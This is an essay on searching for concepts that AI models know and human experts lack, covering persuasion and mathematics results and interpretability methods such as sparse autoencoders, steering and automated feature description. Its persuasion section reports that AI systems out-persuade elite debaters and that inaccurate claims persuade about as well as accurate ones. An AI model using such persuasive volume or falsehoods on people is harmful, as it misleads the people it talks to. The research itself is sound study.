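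People can easily mistake a language model's recall of known results for discovery. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed, which was useful but not new to humans.

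Persuasion is the best-studied case in which the advantage seems to come from computation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI systems try to change strangers' views on British policy issues in text conversations. They measured the change on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

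The debaters seem to have lacked more than a technique, because seeing the AI's technique did not clearly help them. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

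The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Most of the lead therefore seems to come from how much the AI can write. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims matters most. It fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 when they slowed the AI. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters did as well as the slowed AI with only four or five claims per conversation, judging from the paper's figures. Having so many facts available also depends partly on memory, so the two sources overlap. Neither offers a debater much to learn beyond knowing more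 facts and typing faster.

### A test for what remains

These cases suggest a test for any domain. Researchers measure the gap between the model and a group of experts, measure it again after giving the experts reference works, and measure it a third time after also giving them much more time. The part of the gap that closes with reference works was probably due to memory, and the part that closes with more time was probably due to computation. Only the remainder might be due to a concept the experts lack.

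Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems. Experts solve 40% from memory, 55% with a library, and 70% with a library and ten times as much time. Of the 40-point gap between the model and the unaided experts, memory accounts for 15 points and computation for another 15, which leaves 10 to investigate.

Those 10 points do not prove that a concept exists, because the experts may have lost interest or needed even more time. The test can also miss a concept that was new to everyone when the month began, because an expert may invent it during the month and close the gap. Researchers should therefore ask the experts how they solved the problems, and make sure that none of them used an AI system.

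When giving people more time is impractical, researchers can restrict the model instead, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Restricting the model's memory is harder because its knowledge is in its parameters. The nearest equivalent is to choose problems that require few outside facts.

### Comparing four domains

A good domain has a large gap that survives this test, a reliable way to check answers, and experts close enough to the model's level to learn from it.

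| Domain | Size of the gap | How to check an answer | Experts near the model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | Large, including problems open for a decade or more | A computer checks every step, but people must check the statement | Few for each problem, but easy to identify |
| Forecasting | Hard to measure, because luck affects the results | Wait for the event | Tournaments identify them |
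| Persuasion | About 4 to 6 points over experts, and well measured | Survey people before and after, which does not check the truth | Elite debaters and professional canvassers |
| Programming | Probably clearest in speed and volume | Run tests, which show only that the program works | Plentiful |

Persuasion has the best measurements of the four domains. People who had talked to the AI gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence for those who had talked to professional canvassers. But the AI's lead in changing opinions disappeared when it was limited to human speed, so persuasion has already failed the test. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a concept from this domain might be a good way of misleading people.

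Forecasting has suitable experts, because some people consistently beat their peers in tournaments. But noise makes it hard to measure whether teaching has improved their forecasts. Suppose teaching raises a forecaster's share of correct yes-or-no predictions from 60% to 65%. To detect this reliably, researchers would need about 1,500 independent questions before the teaching and another 1,500 after it, and they would have to wait for every outcome. An AI system that wins a tournament may have read more news than its rivals, so a win does not by itself suggest that it has a new concept.

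Programming is more convenient, since tests take seconds and there are many good programmers. But passing a test does not show that the idea behind a program is good. Aenugu notes that language models often write programs in which several pieces of code do the same thing. One would expect this from a system with plenty of computation and little need for a better abstraction.

### Why mathematics is the best choice

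Mathematics currently has the strongest evidence of a gap. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check, and early models solved only a small share of them. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that by October 2026 OpenAI was describing performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks as saturated, meaning too close to the maximum to show further progress.

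Open problems are better evidence, because there is no known answer for the model to remember. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had each been open for at least a decade (The Next Web, *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the company's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts, all from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result for roughly 9% of them. The company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%.

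Some of these results will not hold up. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. The gap would still be large if many of the unverified results failed.

An open problem is close to a ready-made version of the test, because experts have already had years and libraries to work on it. More computation doesn't obviously explain the results either. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person could read that much in 50 to 1,000 hours, and mathematicians may well spend longer on a major problem.

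OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, is a less clear case. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing power. OpenAI denies the allegations. If they were true, both human ideas and large-scale computation would have contributed.

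Researchers looking for concepts should leave out problems that few experts have seriously tried, since a lack of attention could explain the gap. They should also be wary of counterexamples, which make up 21% of the 372 results. A long search can find a counterexample without any new idea, but a proof that something holds in every case is more likely to need one.

The other main attraction is that a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Without Lean, somebody has to review each proof by hand, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs are hard to check without experts. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the October results have a complete Lean proof. However, Lean only checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, and at the time of their analysis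 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. This mismatch matters for finding concepts because researchers who record activations while a model writes a paper could be studying a different argument from the one the computer verified, so they should record activations while the model writes the Lean proof.

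Experts are available and have a reason to take part. A mathematician told Information Age about a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argued in a lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). Mathematicians now have many answers without the ideas behind them, much as chess players had AlphaZero's games before anyone examined its network.

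Access is the biggest practical obstacle. OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders cannot read its activations, and it has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results. Outsiders have to use open models such as Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two of the theorem provers that Zeng and colleagues discuss. The October results don't show how these models compare with experts, so researchers would have to measure the gap again, and they might find that specialists can learn little from an open model.

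A practical project would focus on an area with many similar problems, such as Erdős's problems in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging objects. The stated group could be mathematicians who have published on these problems. Researchers would collect statements that the model can prove in Lean, ask a specialist to confirm that each one matches the intended problem, and search the literature for existing proofs. They would then give the mathematicians the remaining problems, a library, and several weeks to solve them.

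Problems that experts still cannot solve are the most promising source of new concepts. But an idea that appears in only one proof cannot be taught and then tested on unseen cases. The chess study used eight different positions for each concept, while there may be no theorems closely similar to a major one. Researchers would probably have to break long proofs into lemmas, the smaller results that a proof builds on, and look for several that depend on the same step.

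## Producing candidate concepts from a large model

Without AlphaZero's record of rejected lines, researchers who study a language model need another source of candidates. The three main methods require different things from them:

| Method | What researchers supply | When it is preferable |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Many graded attempts at the same problem | A computer can check answers, and the model succeeds only some of the time |
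| Dictionary | A large amount of text from the domain | Nobody knows what to look for |
| Supervised extraction | Examples labelled for one chosen concept | Someone can already recognise the concept |

Researchers can also combine these methods, for instance by building a dictionary and then using graded attempts to choose among its entries. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) combined the two ideas in chess.

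### Contrasting good and bad attempts

The nearest substitute for AlphaZero's rejected lines is a language model's failed attempts. The model normally chooses each token partly at random, so it writes different proofs when given the same theorem many times. Lean accepts some of these proofs and rejects the rest. Researchers record the model's activations during each attempt and look for a direction on which the accepted proofs score higher. Each step is standard, but nobody appears to have found a new concept this way.

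The simplest such direction is the difference in means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting concepts and steering models, define it as:

v = average of h⁺ − average of h⁻

Here h⁺ is the activations from good examples and h⁻ is those from bad ones. Both groups need enough examples for the averages to be stable. If a model proves a theorem in 5% of its attempts, 400 attempts will give about 20 successes. A theorem that it always or never proves gives no contrast, because one group would be empty.

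Lean provides less information than AlphaZero's search did, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere useful. Researchers can partly compensate by stopping a proof partway and having the model finish it 50 times. If 12 continuations succeed from one partial proof and only 1 succeeds from another, the first is probably more promising. They can then examine the step where two attempts diverged, before which the text and activations are identical, instead of comparing whole proofs whose steps don't line up.

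The position in the text where researchers record activations also matters. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work in using the last token of each prompt. The last token of a finished proof would be a poor choice, because by then the model may represent little more than the fact that the proof is complete. The resulting direction would represent only that the proof worked, and a mathematician would learn nothing from it.

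### How a contrast produces a false direction

Successful and failed attempts usually differ in more than one way. Suppose a layer's activations consist of three numbers. The first rises when the model uses a helpful idea, the second rises with the length of the proof, and the third is irrelevant. Two successful attempts have activations (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 2), and two failed attempts have (1, 5, 2) and (1, 6, 2). The means are (3, 1.5, 2) and (1, 5.5, 2), so the difference in means is (2, −4, 0).

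This vector mostly measures shortness. A long proof that uses the idea, (3, 6, 2), scores 6 − 24 = −18. A short proof that doesn't use it, (1, 1, 2), scores higher, at 2 − 4 = −2, even though it counts as a failure.

Researchers reduce this problem with matched pairs, comparing each success with a failure on the same problem, in the same style and of about the same length. In the example, they might pair (3, 1, 2) with (1, 1, 2), and (3, 6, 2) with (1, 6, 2). Both differences are (2, 0, 0), so length cancels out and only the idea remains.

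Comparing many attempts at one theorem keeps the topic fixed, but the resulting direction may represent something trivial, such as the name of a lemma that the good proofs cite. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on related theorems and check whether the same direction separates successes from failures there.

It is easy to train a probe on examples that differ in more than the intended concept. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes to recognise harmful requests. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting the formatting, so the team made it uniform before continuing.

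Wording can mislead in the same way, because much of what looks like detecting a concept can be detecting its vocabulary. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write texts that contained a given concept, then tested how well various methods could tell them from other texts. They measured the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Difference in means scored 0.942 on average over 500 concepts, while a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914.

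Wu and colleagues made the test harder by including texts that used a related word in a different sense, such as a savings bank when the concept is a river bank. Researchers could run the word-counting classifier on their own proof attempts. If it separates the successes from the failures as well as the candidate direction does, they have little reason to think the direction represents an idea.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers think of. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) assumes that the difference between any two activations combines several concepts, and argues that directions estimated from samples usually differ from the ideal one. Matching can also remove too much. A good idea often makes a proof shorter, so comparing only proofs of equal length may exclude the cases in which the idea helped most. It is safer to extract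 the direction both with and without matching on length, and to treat a large difference between the two results as a warning.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Contrasting successes with failures captures whatever separates them, so it usually gives one direction that may mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder produces many directions without grades or labels. It relies on the assumption that a model uses only a few of its concepts at a time.

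The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes in a list of activations, x, and calculates a strength for each dictionary entry, setting most strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

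The first term is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original activations. In the second term, z is the list of strengths, and ‖z‖₁ is their sum because none of them is negative. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises that sum. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could use any number of entries, and individual entries would be unlikely to mean anything.

Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of (3, 4, 0) reconstruct x exactly from the first two entries and add up to 7. Strengths of (0, 0, 5) also reconstruct it exactly, using only the third entry, and add up to 5. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours using the third entry alone.

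A strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower total still. The reconstruction is a little too short, with a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, but the penalty falls to 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. The penalty thus makes every active feature look weaker than it is. Newer designs such as TopK avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

Each direction in the example has a length of 1. Without this restriction, training could double the length of an entry's direction and halve its strength, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

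The dictionary has more entries than the layer has numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries with 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, both small open models. Both dictionaries have 32 entries for every number in the layer. In 2024, other researchers built dictionaries with millions of entries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

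The computing resources required vary just as widely. Nanda told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that his team's comprehensive set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so a university group could feasibly search one layer.

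### What a dictionary misses or distorts

An autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for a perfect copy. Korznikov and colleagues' standard autoencoder reached 0.85 on Gemma-2-2B, leaving 15% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but some of it matters. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on reconstructions were significantly worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request than probes trained on the original activations.

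An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if its dictionary is wrong. Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Each activation combined about 20 directions, and some directions appeared often while others were very rare. They then trained autoencoders of four designs, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

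Almost all the directions that the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. This makes it harder to find new concepts, because a concept that mathematicians have never noticed is probably one that the model rarely uses. Artificial data is simpler than a real model, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the cause of the bias still applies. Training reduces the average error, and a rare concept contributes little to that average.

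One remedy is to train the dictionary on text from the domain, where the concept should be more common. For chat models, Smith and colleagues continued training existing autoencoders on conversations, which closed about half the gap between the autoencoders and ordinary probes.

Absorption is a different problem, caused by the preference for few active entries. The example in Nanda's interview is a feature that responds to words starting with E, except for "elephant". Suppose the activations for "elephant" are (1, 1), with the first number for the initial E and the second for the animal. Separate entries for the two would need strengths that add up to 2. A single elephant entry pointing along (0.71, 0.71) can reproduce the same activations with a strength of about 1.41. Training therefore builds the letter into the elephant entry and switches off the E entry for that word.

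The resulting feature has an unexpected gap. If the feature stood for an unfamiliar concept, researchers could waste a lot of time working out why it doesn't respond to an obvious case. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that the problem is worse in dictionaries that have more entries or allow fewer to be active at once. It also found that one feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. A newer design called Matryoshka seems to reduce absorption considerably, according to Smith and colleagues, but it was one of the three designs that recovered so little in the artificial test.

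Two dictionaries for the same model can also differ substantially. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired up the features to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The dictionaries shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 entries.

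More training runs help, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Older designs that use the penalty on strengths were more consistent than TopK, but TopK was better at recovering the true directions in the artificial test, so neither is clearly the better choice.

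Features found in only one dictionary can still be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other dictionary was unrelated. Keeping only recurring features gives a more reliable list, but it may discard the rare concept researchers were looking for. It is better to pool the features from several runs and treat recurrence as one piece of evidence for a candidate.

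The most damaging results come from networks that have learned little or nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the models' activations. An AI model then described a sample of the features, and the researchers scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where the features were active. In many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models, especially for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters.

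This is probably because text has structure of its own, which survives in a random network. Most features from the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, and a feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to describe. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a model learned anything, and candidates that respond to a single word may only reflect the structure of the text.

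Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they left the model unchanged and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. The dictionary's directions could not change in one version, while in another the directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did just as well on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

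The second version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that starting point, so learning can still change it a lot. Researchers should still run one of these comparisons in their own domain, because the list of candidates is worth very little if random directions yield equally impressive ones.

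### Known concepts and unknown ones

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task by comparing them with ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request they had not seen. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on the unseen kinds. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

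*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did not beat those that used the activations directly. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers admit that they had repeatedly seen promising results disappear once they compared the autoencoders with a strong enough alternative.

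Peng and colleagues accept these findings but think they concern the wrong kind of task. In each case, the researchers chose a concept and then used the autoencoder to detect it or steer with it. Someone who can already name a concept can collect examples and train a probe without a dictionary. A dictionary is useful when the goal is to find the concept, because it provides a list to search.

In one study, researchers trained an autoencoder on representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with them, and had a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternative methods, and people rated them as more helpful. In another study, researchers examined a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the model finished the first line, which ended in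 "it", and the second line ended with "rabbit". The model had apparently planned its rhyme before writing the second line.

The argument is convincing within its scope, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weaker sense than readers might expect. They explain in a footnote that the researcher could not have specified the concept in advance, but may understand it perfectly well afterwards. Their examples show that autoencoders can reveal which familiar concepts, such as "rabbit", a model uses for a task, but leave open whether autoencoders can find concepts in M−H.

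The negative results still matter for that search, because a dictionary with no good feature for harmful intent, which people can define and a simple probe can find, may also lack one for an unfamiliar idea in combinatorics. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not treat harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the probe was detecting a mixture. But they couldn't rule out that the autoencoder failed to learn a concept the model does have.

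A dictionary is worth using at this stage because mistakes do little harm. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers can check a feature once they have found it, so an unreliable one need not spoil the conclusion. Smith and colleagues also see autoencoders as useful for exploration and mention hypothesis generation as a promising case, so the two groups disagree less than their main claims suggest. A mathematics project could adapt the headline method by replacing reader engagement with whether Lean accepts the proof. This would find features associated with success, but failing to find one would be almost no evidence about what the model knows.

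### Extracting a concept from labelled examples

Supervised extraction starts with a concept that researchers have already chosen and a set of labelled examples. Probes and differences in means are simple versions. The recursive feature machine is more elaborate and can also find concepts that depend nonlinearly on the activations. MIT News reported in February 2026 that *Science had published this research as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

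Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the procedure. For each layer, it repeats these steps:

1. Fit a predictor that estimates a prompt's label from the labels of prompts with similar activations.
2. For each training prompt, calculate the gradient, g, which shows how much the prediction would change if each number in the activations changed slightly.
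3. Combine the gradients into a matrix, M, by averaging the products ggᵀ over all the prompts.
4. Return to the first step, using M to give more weight to differences that affect the prediction.

After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction along which the predictions change most overall. For example, two prompts with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1) give the products [4, 2; 2, 1] and [4, −2; −2, 1]. Their average, M, is [4, 0; 0, 1], and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). The second coordinate also affects both predictions, but less strongly and in opposite directions.

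In the next round, the distance between two prompts with activations x and y is √((x − y)ᵀM(x − y)). With this M, a difference in the first number counts twice as much as the same difference in the second. Prompts that differ mainly in the second number are now closer together, so the predictor can give more weight to the differences that matter for the concept.

Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They steered models towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and several concepts at once. For detecting concepts, the advantage of recursive feature machines over simpler methods varied. On one test of whether a model's answer contained made-up information, combining recursive feature machines across layers gave 93.8% accuracy and combining logistic regressions gave 93.5%. On another test, the accuracies were 68.4% and 61.4%, each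 with an uncertainty of about four points. Researchers could reasonably start with logistic regression, which is simpler.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that models have these concepts in them but "they're not all actively exposed". UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the team as concluding that models know more than they express. That may be true, but recursive feature machines share the main limit of ordinary probes, which is that someone has to know a concept before they can label examples of it. For instance, a person can't label a prompt as Shakespearean without knowing what Shakespearean English is. So however powerful the method is, it will first find concepts that people have already named.

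The labels don't have to name a concept, though. If Lean labels each proof as accepted or rejected, a recursive feature machine can also contrast good and bad attempts, and could find a direction that a difference in means would miss. Like a difference in means, it could also pick up differences in length, style or topic instead of what makes a proof good. Supervised methods can also build a set of vectors for known concepts in the domain, such as induction or symmetry. Researchers can then check whether a candidate is just a slight variation on one of these before they spend more time on it.

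### Checking that a candidate affects results

A candidate may be active in successful proofs without contributing to them. Researchers can test directly whether it contributes by steering the model towards the candidate, or removing the candidate, and seeing whether the model proves more or fewer theorems. To remove a candidate with vector v, they calculate h − (v · h)v, where h is the vector of activations and v has length 1. If h is (3, 4, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score v · h is 5, and removing the candidate leaves (0, 0, 1).

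For a dictionary feature, it is better to subtract only that feature's contribution to the reconstruction from the activations. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction would also discard the part the dictionary doesn't explain, which alone could make the model worse.

*AxBench* gives the best idea of how well steering works. Wu and colleagues steered Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards 500 concepts while the models followed ordinary instructions. Another AI model rated each response from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three made the whole score zero. The table shows the average steering scores, alongside the detection scores where a method has one:

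| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a method of further training | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In these results, linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering, so a direction can be an excellent sign of a concept while having little influence on the output. Prompting was successful, but it doesn't help much here because researchers can't ask for a concept that has no name.

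The autoencoders' low score is partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. They relied on existing machine-written labels, which often describe single words rather than broader ideas. When they used labelled examples to choose each concept's feature, the autoencoders' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders came close to LoRA when features were selected and labelled with their own supervised method. LoRA, a widely used form of further training, averaged 0.615 in the original comparison. The right features can evidently steer a model fairly well, but this way of selecting them also needs labels.

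*AxBench* also gives a response credit for including a concept, which is an easier test than a mathematics project would need, because a model can mention the Golden Gate Bridge without using any knowledge about it. A useful mathematical concept has to help the model prove theorems, so researchers should judge steering by how many proofs Lean accepts.

A fall in that number is weak evidence without a baseline. For every method they used, Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction, so a large enough push in any direction will probably harm a model's proofs. For comparison, researchers should steer with random directions at the same strength, and remove random directions that account for a similar share of the activations. They should also choose the strength on one set of problems and measure the effect on another, as Wu and colleagues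 did.

Suppose a model proves 60% of 200 unseen lemmas normally, 59% with a random direction removed, and 45% with the candidate direction removed. If removing the candidate barely changes the model's results on unrelated lemmas, the candidate probably matters for this type of problem. If those results fall just as far, the direction may represent something general, such as the ability to write valid Lean code.

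If steering improves the model's performance, that is stronger evidence, because damage rarely makes a model better. But the direction might just make the model write longer or more careful proofs, so researchers should also check whether a prompt telling it to take more care produces the same improvement. Many good candidates won't produce an improvement, because the model already uses the concept wherever it helps. Removal is the better test for those, although it can miss a concept that the model represents in several places.

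Researchers cannot run this check on a whole dictionary, because 131,072 entries and 200 lemmas would require more than 26 million proof attempts. They can narrow the list to features that are more active in successful proofs than in failed ones. But even if none of the features on a shortlist of 1,000 had any effect, about one would show a fall of 15 points by chance. Any feature that passes therefore needs a second test on lemmas not used in the first.

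## Describing and sifting candidates by machine

If a dictionary had 16 million features and 1.75% of them survived filtering, the rate in the chess study, about 280,000 would remain. Each grandmaster in that study learned from only three or four concepts, so going through the list once would take at least 70,000 experts of that standard. The rate may not carry over, because AlphaZero's candidates came from rejected lines of play rather than a dictionary. But even a rate a hundred times lower would leave 2,800 features, enough to occupy 700 experts. Machines therefore have to do most of the sifting, and the usual first step is to have a language model describe each feature.

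### Describing a feature and scoring the description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, introduced a method that later work followed in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked for a short explanation of the neuron's activity. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. This test is called simulation, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

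Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders and made the scoring cheaper. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
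3. Give the description to a scoring model, and test whether it can tell where the feature is active in other passages.

One version of the third step, called detection, has the scoring model read whole passages and predict whether each one activates the feature. Another, called fuzzing, has it read passages with certain tokens marked and predict whether the feature activates on those tokens.

Suppose the description is "the start of a proof by contradiction", and 10 of 20 new passages activate the feature. The scoring model marks 8 of those 10 as matching the description, along with 1 of the other 10. It classifies 8 + 9 = 17 passages correctly, so the detection score is 0.85. With so few passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.97. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature in their main comparisons, which makes the interval considerably narrower.

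Testing a description on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also overstates its accuracy, because a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages. If the scoring model correctly labels 80% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, the description scores 0.85 on an even split. But in a million passages, of which 100 activate the feature, the model would pick out 80 of those 100 along with about 100,000 that don't activate it, so the description would be far too broad.

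The choice of inactive passages matters too. If a feature is active on the word "suppose" only where it opens a proof by contradiction, the description "the word 'suppose'" will still score well when the inactive passages are random web text, which rarely contains the word. Including passages that use "suppose" in other ways would show that the description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to refine how they select inactive passages.

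The text used to describe features also has to suit them. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the open model Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in 10 million tokens of text, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the model's training data, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. Passages for finding mathematical ideas should therefore come from proofs, or the rarest features may never get a description.

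### What a search costs

Paulo and colleagues published costs for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. The table uses their figures for scoring with Llama 70B, except for the embedding score, which uses a much smaller model to measure how similar a description is to each passage.

| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Cost for 16 million (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $50 | $8,000 |
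| Detection | $588 | $94,000 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $108,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $576,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $3.0 million |

Simulating 16 million features token by token would have cost $35 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scoring model. Writing the descriptions is much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 per million features, but this looks low, because the example passages alone would cost over $400 at the price per token implied by their detection figure.

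The tests that need less compute agree fairly well with human judgement. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection and only 0.32 with embedding. Embedding is therefore suitable for a rough first pass at most.

### How stable the scores are

A useful score should stay about the same when researchers repeat the test with different examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, and they count a share below 0.5 as poor.

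When only the random choice of passages changed, the stability of detection scores was 0.18 and 0.07 on the two models. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was much steadier when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions (0.82 and 0.93) or used a different model to write them (0.75 and 0.85). Fuzzing's stability never exceeded 0.35, so it is a poor choice as the only score, despite its good agreement with human raters.

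These values can make the test look worse than it is if most features in a sample are about equally easy to describe. But a search that keeps features above or below a cutoff depends on individual scores, and an average over all features hides changes in those scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores were quite stable while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

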